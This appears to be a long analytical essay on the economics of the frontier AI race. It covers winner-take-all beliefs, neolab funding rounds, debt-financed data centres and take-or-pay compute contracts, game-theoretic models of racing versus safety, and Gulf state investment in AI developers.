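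A leader could also turn a temporary lead into a lasting one by keeping its best tools from its rivals. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with hidden safeguards that made it less useful for building frontier models, but backed down after researchers protested. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, objected that Anthropic was using its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, and that this would increase the imbalance of power. Anthropic said it added the safeguards to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its rules.

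The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), explain why today's fierce competition may not last. Economies of scale favour the biggest developers, and one general model can do the work of many specialised ones. As training costs rise, fewer companies can pay them, and the largest may come to dominate the market. This is a serious argument that a handful of companies will dominate, but a weaker one that a single company will win. Abundant capital also makes a single winner less likely for a while, because it keeps companies at the frontier that would otherwise have dropped out. Investors further reduce the chance of a single winner when they fund several rivals at once.

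The record of short leads comes mostly from years when people did nearly all the research, and believers in recursive self-improvement expect the pattern to break. Some evidence supports them. Getting Claude to run on a new kind of chip used to take dozens of Anthropic engineers several months, according to Brown, and in 2026 the company's Mythos model did it for AMD's chips in three days. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily AI use rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 by late August. But the first example is a well-defined engineering job, described by a company that was selling shares, and the second measures how much researchers use AI, not how much they discover. Both companies are also speeding up, so neither gains a lead just by doing so.

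Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that AI has become a very useful coding tool but that AGI will need new ideas, which faster coding won't supply. If he is right, developers will all get faster at the same kind of work and probably stay close together. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that even the first country to build AGI would achieve military domination.

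So far, the winner-take-all belief has therefore described the industry poorly. The makers of the best models of 2025 and 2026 haven't moved beyond their competitors' reach, although Anthropic's 2023 prediction was about the cycles that follow, which are only beginning. The version of the belief that depends on recursive self-improvement remains unresolved, and a developer can keep believing it no matter how many ordinary leads disappear.

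### Sincere belief, sales talk and the effect of funding

Private statements can also be insincere. Altman's 2015 email went to Musk, who became one of OpenAI's main donors, so Altman may have been trying to win his support. Sutskever's 2017 email is better evidence because it risked losing that support. Musk replied by threatening to stop funding OpenAI, and he left its board five months later.

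Large spending commitments are also better evidence of what a company's leaders believe than their speeches are. According to 虎嗅网, Anthropic has promised to pay more than $530 billion for computing and equipment over the next eight to ten years, before it knows what demand will be. This is strong evidence that its leaders expect AI to be valuable, but weaker evidence that they expect one winner, because a confident company in an ordinary growing market might sign similar contracts.

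Anthropic's ownership rules will make its motives a little easier to infer. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organised by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust with no financial stake can choose most of the directors. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't easily order Anthropic to hurry. If it does hurry, its leaders' beliefs and its need for future funding are likelier causes than shareholder pressure.

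Sincere investors and founders can still be predictably overoptimistic. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists overconfidence and the "winner's curse" among the biases of a young industry full of venture-backed start-ups. The winner's curse is that when several bidders estimate the value of something uncertain, the highest bidder tends to overpay. If ten investors value a developer at anything from $60 billion to $140 billion, and the truth is $100 billion, the investor who sets the price will probably be one who guessed too high. Founders are selected in a similar way. Those who expect AI to become a competitive business with thin profits give investors little reason to pay a high price, so the money tends to go to founders who expect to win something enormous.

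Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in November 2026, above the $70 to $78 it had suggested. *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) called it the largest listing ever. At that price, the shares Anthropic had planned to sell would bring in about $66.5 billion before fees. A rival's board may see the price as a sign that well-informed people expect a huge prize, and decide that it can't risk being left out, even though many buyers were presumably paying for Anthropic's revenue growth.

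At OpenAI, the belief that the first to AGI wins everything came before the funding, but funding has since given many more people a reason to hold it. If funding stopped, the founders who worried about an AGI dictatorship in 2017 would probably still believe it, but boards that adopted it because rivals' valuations were rising might not.

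## Mega-rounds and the entry of new developers

In *The Rise of the NeoLab*, the venture capital firm Radical Ventures counts more than 40 "neolabs" that together raised $40 billion in roughly the three years after ChatGPT came out. A neolab is a start-up whose founders, usually researchers from an established developer, seek a technical breakthrough before a product. The firm explains that the frontier had looked closed to newcomers soon after ChatGPT's release because start-ups didn't seem able to raise enough money, a handful of companies employed most of the leading researchers, and the big cloud companies had each partnered with a developer.

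Leonis Capital, an investor, counts $94.3 billion invested in 119 neolabs since 2024, according to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), a Chinese version of its research. Leonis includes robotics and AI for science, and most of the companies on its list don't compete with OpenAI. Radical Ventures counts only $15 billion invested in the neolabs that pursue general intelligence, against nearly $400 billion in the established frontier developers, or about one dollar for every 27. Radical invests in neolabs, so it has some reason to make the field sound active.

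### From a funding round to a rival

A mega-round is a private funding round of $100 million or more. A new developer spends most of the money on researchers and rented computing power, and can put both to work within weeks. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop with three colleagues in August 2026. Dean wrote in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that by December the company had raised $1.2 billion in its seed round (a start-up's first big sale of shares), hired 43 people and run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", in which AI agents try to improve the company's models and infrastructure.

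But $1.2 billion would have covered only about two months of Anthropic's computing bill in 2025. A start-up with that much money can run a lot of experiments, but it can't match a frontier developer's spending for long. It has to find a cheaper method or raise more money.

Investors have little evidence to use when they price a neolab's next funding round. Biotech companies also need years of research before they earn anything, but each phase of a clinical trial gives their investors a reason to raise or lower the price. Leonis found that neolabs offer few such milestones. Investors therefore look at who founded the company, who has agreed to join it and how eagerly other investors bought shares in the last round, so strong demand in one round can justify a higher price in the next.

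A first model can help a new developer raise money, though perhaps less than one would expect. Mirendil, which builds AI agents that do AI research, raised $200 million in June 2026 at a valuation of about $1 billion. In October it published a coding model that, according to Mirendil (2026), one researcher and a group of agents had trained in 3.5 months with less than $10 million of computing. In November it raised another $1 billion. *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that The Wall Street Journal put the new valuation at $5 billion. Reports of talks at that valuation had appeared in September, before the company published its result, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*, so the model may explain less of the increase than the timing suggests.

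Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion before it had a product. In July 2026 it released Inkling, the first model it had trained from scratch, and presented it as a model for people to adapt to their own needs (Thinking Machines Lab, *Inkling*, 2026). The company admitted that Inkling wasn't the best model available, according to Constantin's *Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026). The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that the company was soon negotiating a new round at a valuation of $40 billion or more, over three times its previous valuation. The chip maker Nvidia might supply about half the money, according to Dina's *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (2026).

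Investors also expect to lose less if a neolab fails than if an ordinary start-up does, because a larger company may pay for the team even if the neolab never sells anything. Radical Ventures writes that a growing number of investors treat elite researchers as an asset class, which seems to offer some protection against losses.

Most founders of the new developers came from established ones. Mirendil's founders had left Anthropic after barely a year, according to *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026). David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing AI, now runs Ineffable Intelligence. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company was worth $5 billion. *Former DeepMind world-model researchers' startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026) reported that other DeepMind researchers, who had worked on models that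 simulate virtual worlds, were negotiating to raise up to $700 million for their company, Emulate. Each departure that leads to a billion-dollar valuation presumably makes other researchers more willing to leave.

### What became of the entrants

The table lists the best-known entrants and only their main funding rounds. The time to a first model starts at each company's founding, except for Mirendil, where it starts at the public launch.

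| Company | Main rounds and valuations | Wait for first model | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (2022) | $1.3 billion at $4 billion (June 2023) | About a year | Microsoft hired most of the staff in 2024 |
| xAI (March 2023) | $6 billion at $24 billion (May 2024); $20 billion at about $230 billion (January 2026) | 8 months | Reached the frontier in 2025; now part of SpaceX |
| Mistral (April 2023) | €105 million at €240 million (June 2023); €1.7 billion at €11.7 billion (September 2025) | 5 months | A substantial European business, behind the frontier |
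| Reflection (2024) | $2 billion at $8 billion (October 2025) | None in its first 18 months | Moved from coding agents to open models |
| Safe Superintelligence (June 2024) | $1 billion at $5 billion (September 2024); $2 billion at $32 billion (April 2025) | None in its first 18 months | Small and devoted to research |
| Thinking Machines (February 2025) | $2 billion at $12 billion (July 2025) | 17 months | Behind the frontier by its own account |
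| Mirendil (June 2026) | $200 million at about $1 billion (June 2026); $1 billion at a reported $5 billion (November 2026) | 4 months | One coding model and a research tool in testing |
| Discovery Loop (August 2026) | $1.2 billion (December 2026); it had reportedly sought a valuation of about $10 billion | None by December 2026 | Too new to judge |

Only xAI has led an independent index of general capability. Inflection came close on its own tests. It is fairer to exclude the two youngest companies, which have had no time to try, leaving one success in six.

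Starting the count in 2023 makes entry look harder than it was because it leaves out Anthropic. Anthropic was founded in 2021, also with money from outside investors. With it included, two entrants have reached the frontier, and both later raised tens of billions of dollars. None of the companies that raised only one or two billion dollars have reached the frontier.

Some entrants, including Inflection, ended in an "acqui-hire", a deal in which a larger company hires the staff and leaves most of the business behind. Adept and Character.AI, which each raised mega-rounds in March 2023, also ended this way in 2024, when Amazon hired Adept's founders and Google rehired Character.AI's. S&P Global (2026) expects more such deals among companies that raised money during the excitement of 2024.

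Safe Superintelligence doesn't fit the simple story that money makes developers hurry. OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded it with a promise to keep research free from short-term commercial pressure. Its valuation rose more than sixfold in seven months without a product. Investors gave it the means to go faster, but it released nothing publicly.

### xAI and Inflection

Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful models. The company released its first model, Grok, that November. A filing the next month showed that it had raised only about $135 million from outside investors, so xAI did not need a mega-round to build its first model, which was not at the frontier.

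xAI raised the $6 billion in May 2024. By September, after 122 days of work, it had 100,000 Nvidia chips running in a former factory in Memphis, and it doubled that number about three months later. It trained Grok 3 there and released it in February 2025. That July, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Grok 4 first on its index of general capability, slightly ahead of OpenAI's and Google's best models. xAI had reached the top of the index 14 months after its first mega-round, although critics faulted its approach to safety.

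Few other founders could have done this with the same $6 billion. Musk owned a social network that supplied users and data for Grok, and he had Nvidia send X and xAI thousands of chips that Tesla had reserved. His emails to OpenAI's founders show that his motive also predated the funding. The investment therefore explains the size of the Memphis cluster better than it explains why Musk founded xAI.

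xAI's lead was brief, since OpenAI's GPT-5 passed Grok 4 the next month. Staying close took much more money. The law firm Cravath (2026) lists a $7.5 billion round in the second half of 2025, and the $20 billion round followed in January. By February 2026 half of the twelve founders had left and SpaceX had bought the company. Still, when six leading AI and chip companies signed a White House safety accord in September 2026, xAI was among them, as the economist Li Gan noted in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

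Inflection had far more money than xAI at the same stage. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman started it with two partners in 2022, and in June 2023 it raised $1.3 billion, nearly ten times what xAI had raised from outsiders by that December. It planned a cluster of 22,000 chips. In March 2024 it announced a model that nearly matched GPT-4 in Inflection's own tests, with 40% as much training compute. Less than two weeks later, Suleyman and most of the staff left for Microsoft, which paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models.

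Inflection's researchers had done what investors paid them to do, but the company's chatbot, Pi, had only about a million daily users and brought in little revenue. Inflection needed another, larger round to train a better model. Capital was generally available, since xAI raised $6 billion two months after Inflection's staff left, but investors preferred Musk. A first mega-round seems to fund one serious attempt, and staying in the race depends on the next round.

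Inflection's investors reportedly got back slightly more than they had put in, so its failure probably did little to discourage others. The failure may not have reduced the number of developers either. Microsoft, a much richer company, had relied on OpenAI for its best models. It then hired Suleyman and much of the team that venture investors had paid to assemble, and put him in charge of its consumer AI business, which released a large model of its own in August 2025.

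### Effects on the established developers

The most visible effect of all this money is on the price of researchers. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) describes a company with no product that raised $1 billion in nine months at a valuation of $6 billion, or roughly $250 million per employee. Mirendil's first valuation came to about $50 million for each of its 20 staff. Employees don't own the whole company and can't easily sell what they do own, but an established developer that wants to keep a good researcher has to compete with valuations like these.

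Established companies also compete with start-ups for staff. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which Meta could pay from its advertising profits. Thinking Machines has suffered from this competition too. Стаценко reports in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that a third of its team has left, some of them for Meta. Without venture capital, the bidding would probably be less intense, but it wouldn't stop.

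Some departures take people out of the frontier race. Dina (2026) reported in *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* that Wang had left to start a drug-discovery company and was in talks to raise $200 million at a $2 billion valuation. The company had no name or product.

An incumbent can also profit when its staff leave for start-ups. Alphabet bought shares in Discovery Loop. Google invested in Mirendil, whose chief executive once worked at DeepMind, and rents computing power to it. Mirendil also runs Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on its research platform. These start-ups are customers of the companies they might later challenge, which gives the incumbents less reason to treat new ones as threats.

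It is harder to show that entrants have made incumbents release models sooner. The best evidence is that after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". So a new competitor can lead OpenAI to release models sooner. But DeepSeek had grown out of a hedge fund and hadn't raised venture capital, and Altman was responding to a strong model rather than a large funding round. Most neolabs have not yet released a model that incumbents could respond to.

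### Do more developers make the race faster?

Entry might change how every developer uses its resources, even if no single entrant causes much concern. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, examines how entry affects the trade-off between speed and safety by keeping the industry's total resources fixed and splitting them among more firms. Each firm then puts a larger share of its resources into speed.

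Suppose, with invented numbers, that the industry has 100 units of resources. A single firm might put 40 into speed and 60 into safety, since it has no rival to beat. If five firms have 20 units each, each might put 15 into speed and 5 into safety. The total put into speed rises from 40 to 75 and the total for safety falls from 60 to 25, even though no one has raised new money. The firms behave this way because only the winner gets the prize, while a catastrophe harms them all whoever causes it.

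In the model, when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, each one races even though it would lose on average by reaching AGI. Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago's policy school that a firm that stays out will suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

That critical number also determines whether extra money makes the race more dangerous. When there are fewer firms than that, more resources per firm lower the risk of catastrophe, because each firm can pay for safety as well as speed. When there are more, extra resources raise the risk. A mega-round for a new developer adds a competitor as well as money, so in this model it is more dangerous than giving the same sum to one of a few existing firms. The paper therefore suggests that governments might limit the number of competitors and support those that remain. It also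 finds that a public project that puts safety first could make private firms more cautious.

Gan's model supports the same conclusion. In it, a lab will wait another month only if the reduction in danger makes up for its worse chance of winning. In his example with three labs, that month must cut the industry's cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk of catastrophe, by about 0.083. With a fourth lab, his formula gives about 0.123, so each lab needs a much stronger safety reason to wait. This assumes that the industry's total hazard doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab adds its own fixed hazard, labs may put less into research as others enter, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

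Competition doesn't always lead firms to enter, however. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a firm may prefer to delay deploying AI and learn from its rivals' experiments. It will go first only if the advantage of doing so outweighs the value of watching a rival take the risk.

A more direct objection to the idea that entry speeds up the race is that newcomers slow the leaders by spreading researchers and chips more thinly. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of computing, so four times as many chips double it. Under that assumption, a leader that loses a tenth of its computing to start-ups slows by only about 5%. But if ten companies split one company's chips equally, each works at about 32% of the original pace. The whole industry slows to that pace if they all make the same discoveries separately, but it moves about three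 times as fast as the single company did if they make different discoveries and quickly learn from one another.

New developers presumably have mixed effects on the speed of AI progress. Researchers who change jobs carry ideas with them, and some neolabs were founded to try methods that the large developers have neglected, so new and large developers don't simply repeat each other's work. But if AGI requires one enormous training run, only the company with the most computing power matters, and splitting chips among more companies delays AGI.

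These calculations and *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* both assume equal firms, so neither fits the neolabs very well. Discovery Loop has 43 staff and no released model, and it won't affect Google's spending on safety the way xAI might. The neolabs that pursue general intelligence also have too little money to take many chips from the leaders. For now, the neolabs probably change the pace of the race only a little in either direction, unless one grows as large as xAI.

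Cheaper entry could change that. If a single researcher can train a competitive coding model for under $10 million, entering the race has become much cheaper, even though leading it hasn't. Chip rental prices were also falling by early December 2026 as sellers tried to clear their stock, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. Amit Jain, who runs Luma AI, called this a "welcome correction" for neolabs. A downturn that reduces funding for neolabs could therefore also let them buy more computing power with each dollar, so entry may fall by less than funding does.

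## Debt and long-term compute contracts

A start-up can pay for its first experiments by selling shares, but the largest AI data centres increasingly depend on borrowed money. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle used to carry less debt than most American companies because their profits covered their investment. In 2025 the big cloud companies sold more than $100 billion of bonds, most of them for terms of over five years, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). Capacity's *Meta's $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* (2026) reported that by July 2026 some estimates put new AI-related debt of all kinds at roughly $100 billion a quarter.

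Lending by private credit funds has grown quickly too. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the funds had over $200 billion in loans outstanding to AI firms, up from almost nothing, and estimated that the figure could reach $300–600 billion by 2030. Their category includes "big data" and cloud companies, so much of this money probably went to firms that don't train frontier models. The funds charged AI firms 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark rate, almost the same as the 6.1 they charged other borrowers.

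A lender earns the same interest whether a developer does fairly well or builds AGI, so it only needs to believe that the borrower will repay. Debt can therefore bring in money from people who don't expect a decisive prize.

### How Meta financed Hyperion

Hyperion is a data-centre campus that Meta is building in Louisiana. Meta (2025) announced the main terms that October, and the deal works like this:

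1. Meta and funds run by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, formed a joint venture to own the campus. The funds took 80% and put in about $7 billion. Meta kept 20%, contributed land and unfinished buildings, and received about $3 billion in cash.
2. Beignet Investor, a special-purpose company that exists only for this project, borrowed $27.3 billion by selling bonds. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of them, according to Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new* (2025), which called it the largest private debt offering ever.
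3. Meta manages the construction. It owes full rent even if the buildings are late, though it gets credits back gradually, and it pays for any overrun beyond 105% of the budget.
4. Meta rents the whole campus, and the rent repays the bondholders.
5. Meta can leave every four years. If it does, the owners sell the campus and pay the bondholders first, as Earthjustice's *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms LLC* describes. For the first 16 years, Meta must cover a shortfall up to a cap.

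Lenders normally refuse to let a tenant leave early. *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), by Clifford Chance, a law firm that advised on Hyperion, explains that rating a bond like this largely means rating the lease behind it. Meta's guarantee makes a four-year lease acceptable to people lending until 2049. S&P rated the bonds A+, one level below Meta itself. The bondholders are relying much more on Meta's advertising business than on any forecast about superintelligence.

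The arrangement costs Meta extra. The bonds pay 6.58% interest, compared with about 5.44% on Meta's own long-term bonds, according to *Study*, by the investor findvalue23. On $27.3 billion, the difference is about $310 million in the first year. In return, the debt stays off Meta's balance sheet. BIS calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing" because they are economically much like debt. Meta's auditor, EY, accepted this accounting treatment but flagged it as a critical audit matter, according to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026).

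Meta's willingness to pay this premium suggests that even a very profitable company wanted to protect its capacity to borrow. Meta also gets the valuable right to leave after four years, so not all of the $310 million is the price of keeping debt off its balance sheet.

### Loans against chips

The $27 billion covers Hyperion's buildings, power and cooling, but not its chips. Companies can borrow against chips separately, as the cloud company CoreWeave did in 2023 when it borrowed $2.3 billion with Nvidia chips as collateral. If the borrower stops paying, the lender can take the chips and sell them or rent them out.

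Chips lose their value within a few years, so lenders want their money back quickly. A $10 billion loan at 7%, repaid in equal instalments, costs about $0.9 billion a year over 25 years but about $2.4 billion a year over five. A company that borrows against chips therefore has to earn money from them soon.

Capacity reports that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged a $35 billion facility for Anthropic's computing. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company has also signed five-year leases with rent totaling $125.2 billion before interest, or about $25 billion a year. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Lauricella's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, called using chips as collateral "just crazy" but noted that the chips bring in revenue.

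Capacity warns of a mismatch between bonds that run to 2049 and chips that last three to five years. This is less of a concern for Hyperion because the bonds paid for buildings, which can house several generations of chips. The larger risk is that neither Meta nor anyone else will want that much computing in the 2040s.

### Contracts that developers must pay regardless

OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their computing from other companies' data centres. Many of their contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning the developer pays for a minimum amount of computing whether or not it uses it. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, including minimum-spend deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic can end those three deals only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and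 doesn't fix the problem, though it can also drop certain blocks of Microsoft's computing if they are never delivered. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms.

Some large contracts are easier for a developer to leave. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quoted. The payments would total about $45 billion over the full term, but Anthropic was committed to less than $4 billion at any one time.

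Suppliers want firm contracts partly so that they can borrow. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports Morgan Stanley's finding that data-centre builders and chip suppliers borrow against large companies' promises to pay. Construction can then begin before the large company has paid anything or recorded a debt.

### How much the companies have promised

By the end of October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had promised more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). About $1.3 trillion was for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. Alphabet's share was over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Some of the money is for consumer devices and film or music licences, and some won't fall due for decades.

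OpenAI has signed contracts worth $730.4 billion by AIStockWire's count, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reported that a July presentation put OpenAI's planned spending on computing and infrastructure at about $856 billion from 2026 to 2030. In February OpenAI had given investors a figure of about $600 billion, which may have covered less.

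Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments depend on what is counted. Forlini found $542–567 billion in the October prospectus. Kahn included chip leases and got as much as $750 billion (*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026), while Mowshowitz read the prospectus as showing roughly $800 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the amended filing of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. About half is due before the end of 2030, and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

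These totals overlap, so adding them together would count some commitments twice. For example, Oracle made many of its lease and purchase commitments to fulfill its $300 billion contract with OpenAI. The companies could also renegotiate some contracts if business went badly.

### Does a fixed bill make developers hurry?

Debt and long-term compute contracts could speed up the race because the payments fall due every month, whatever a developer earns. A developer that postpones a new model keeps paying without the revenue the model would have brought in.

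Suppose a developer earns $4 billion a month from its current model and would earn $6 billion a month with a new one. Computing costs $48 billion a year and everything else costs $20 billion. The table compares releasing the new model on 1 January with releasing it on 1 April, first under a take-or-pay contract, then under a contract in which computing always costs two-thirds of revenue. All figures are invented, and those in the table are in billions of dollars for the year.

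| | Release on time | Three months late |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 72 | 66 |
| Other costs | 20 | 20 |
| Computing, take-or-pay | 48 | 48 |
| Left over, take-or-pay | 4 | −2 |
| Computing, pay for use | 48 | 44 |
| Left over, pay for use | 4 | 2 |

The delay costs $6 billion under take-or-pay ($2 billion a month) and $2 billion under pay-for-use (about $0.7 billion a month). Take-or-pay costs more because the developer has to pay for computing even when its customers don't use it. The developer might recover some of that value by using the spare chips for research or testing.

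But a larger fixed bill doesn't by itself make delay more expensive. If the developer owed $60 billion instead of $48 billion, a three-month delay would still cost it $6 billion. Heavy commitments create survival pressure mainly at developers that are short of cash.

Anthropic doesn't seem to be in that position. It owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, just over four times its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. But Mowshowitz found that it had $131 billion on hand even before its stock-market listing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that it plans for growth near the bottom tenth of what it thinks possible, so that it can still pay if demand falls short. In its prospectus, however, Anthropic warns that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

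OpenAI is more exposed. In a July presentation, it projected revenue of about $36 billion in 2026, while its planned spending on computing and infrastructure averages $171 billion a year through 2030. Partners will finance much of that, but OpenAI still expects to spend $278 billion more cash than it brings in over the period. It needs investors to keep funding it for years, and a disappointing release would make that harder.

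These contracts may be a result of racing as well as a cause, since developers chose to sign them. Amodei worries that a company with too little compute will lose customers to competitors, and that motive for signing comes from rivalry rather than easy credit. But a contract can still bind a developer that has changed its mind. If Anthropic's leaders decided in 2029 that the race was a mistake, the company would still owe most of the money.

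### Two predictions about debt

Economists disagree about whether debt makes companies compete harder. In *Oligopoly and Financial Structure*, their 1986 article on limited liability, Brander and Lewis argued that it does. Suppose a company owes $60 billion, and strong and weak demand are equally likely. A small data centre would earn $70 billion either way. A large one would earn $120 billion if demand is strong and nothing if it is weak, or $60 billion on average. Without debt, the owners would prefer the small one. With the debt, they would keep $10 billion from the small one but an average of $30 billion from the large one, so they build the large one.

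A rival that expects this may build less, which makes the aggressive choice even more attractive. If both companies borrow, both build too much. Lenders who charge for the risk in advance can weaken or reverse the effect, as in the earlier two-firm contest.

Judith Chevalier's research on American supermarkets suggests, by contrast, that debt can weaken competition. In the 1980s, buyers took over many chains with borrowed money that the chains then had to repay (leveraged buyouts, or LBOs). *Capital Structure and Product-Market Competition* (1995) found that local rivals' share prices rose when a chain announced a buyout, which suggests that investors expected weaker competition. Rivals were also more likely to open or expand stores in areas where chains had been bought out this way. *Do LBO Supermarkets Charge More?*, also from 1995, found that prices rose after a buyout where the chain's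 rivals also had a lot of debt.

A likely reason is that low prices are a kind of investment. They attract shoppers who may stay for years, but they reduce current income, which an indebted chain needs. Prices fell in some places where the rivals had little debt, and indebted chains tended to leave those markets. Chevalier took this as a sign that the stronger rivals were trying to drive the indebted chains out.

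For AI developers, the equivalent of a low price might be a huge training run that won't pay off for two years. An indebted developer could postpone that run and release a smaller model now. It would then compete less on the size of its training runs and more on how often it releases models. Alphabet, meanwhile, might spend more if it thought a financially stretched rival was about to give up.

The supermarket evidence fits the AI boom badly in one respect, because the supermarkets' debt mostly paid off previous shareholders and added no shops, while AI debt pays for new data centres. Borrowing should therefore expand what AI companies can do while construction continues. A squeeze like the one in Chevalier's studies becomes more likely afterwards, if payments fall due and nobody will lend more.

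Who has borrowed also matters. Oracle, which runs data centres for OpenAI, raised about $43 billion of debt in its 2026 financial year, and S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to one level above junk. In November 2026 Oracle said that new sales of shares and bonds, together with supplier financing, had fully funded its OpenAI contract, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). If OpenAI couldn't pay, its shareholders could lose their shares but wouldn't owe Oracle the rest of the $300 billion contract, while Oracle would still owe its bondholders.

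OpenAI therefore has something like the incentive that Brander and Lewis described, even though the debt is on Oracle's books. OpenAI's owners keep most of the gain if AI demand is enormous and leave part of the loss to others if it isn't. The incentive is much weaker at Google DeepMind and Meta, because DeepMind's parent and Meta's main business can pay the bills and would have to. Chevalier's studies may be a better guide to Oracle, which needs cash soon, but Oracle doesn't decide when OpenAI releases a model. On balance, debt probably makes OpenAI somewhat bolder for now and has less effect on developers with rich owners.

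### Chips, power and grid connections

Borrowed money takes time to become a working data centre. In July 2026, investors were considering bonds for Meta's campus in El Paso, Texas, which won't open until 2028. Most of what companies borrow for new sites this year will therefore affect models they train two or more years from now.

Clifford Chance calls power the main risk in a data centre. The grid may connect a site late or cut its supply at busy times, and lenders don't want that to let the tenant out of the lease. Rolfes distinguishes computing that Anthropic has contracted for from computing that has power, permits and working machines. If a project is late, Anthropic must limit how much customers use, turn some away, or buy scarcer computing elsewhere. A company under pressure from a fixed bill still can't speed up a release that is waiting for electricity.

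Developers can still use money to get existing computing capacity from one another quickly. SpaceX, which owns xAI, trains its Grok models at its Colossus data centres, but its May 2026 deal gave Anthropic some of that capacity within weeks. The deal sped up Anthropic's work without any new construction, though it presumably reduced what xAI could do.

Higher spending eventually eases these limits by encouraging suppliers to expand. Axios reports that Google's purchase commitments rose from $72.5 billion in 2025 to $707 billion by mid-2026, and that such commitments explain much of the growth of memory-chip makers. Because new capacity takes a long time to build, data centres that lenders financed before a crash could still open a year or two after it.

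## Investors who want influence more than returns

An ordinary investor in OpenAI or Anthropic makes money only if the shares become more valuable. Governments, cloud companies and chip makers have also bought shares, but they can gain in other ways. Abu Dhabi gets data centres, Amazon gets a customer for its cloud, and Nvidia sells more chips. Investors like these may therefore keep putting in money after others have stopped.

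### What the investors get

MGX, a company that Abu Dhabi set up in 2024 to invest in AI, owns shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026, according to Sacra. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI would run part of the computing. The Emirates promised to fund data centres at least as large in the United States, and expected to receive more of the advanced chips whose export the US government controls. Saudi Arabia has made a similar bargain on a smaller scale. Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign fund, invested $3 billion in xAI and agreed to build a 500-megawatt data centre with it. A country planning for an economy that depends less on oil may value such a data centre more than a good return on the shares.

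Not every state fund invests this way. GIC, which manages Singapore's reserves, co-led two of Anthropic's rounds in 2026 and looks much like any other long-term investor. Qatar's fund, which Anthropic (2025) named among the significant investors in its September 2025 round, may be somewhere in between.

In 2024 Anthropic refused Saudi investment on national-security grounds. In July 2025 Dario Amodei told staff, in a message that Wired published, that the company would seek money from the Gulf after all, because staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators, and that the hope of further investment could give them some soft power. The message is unusually direct evidence that a developer expected a shortage of capital to hold it back and relaxed a principle to raise more.

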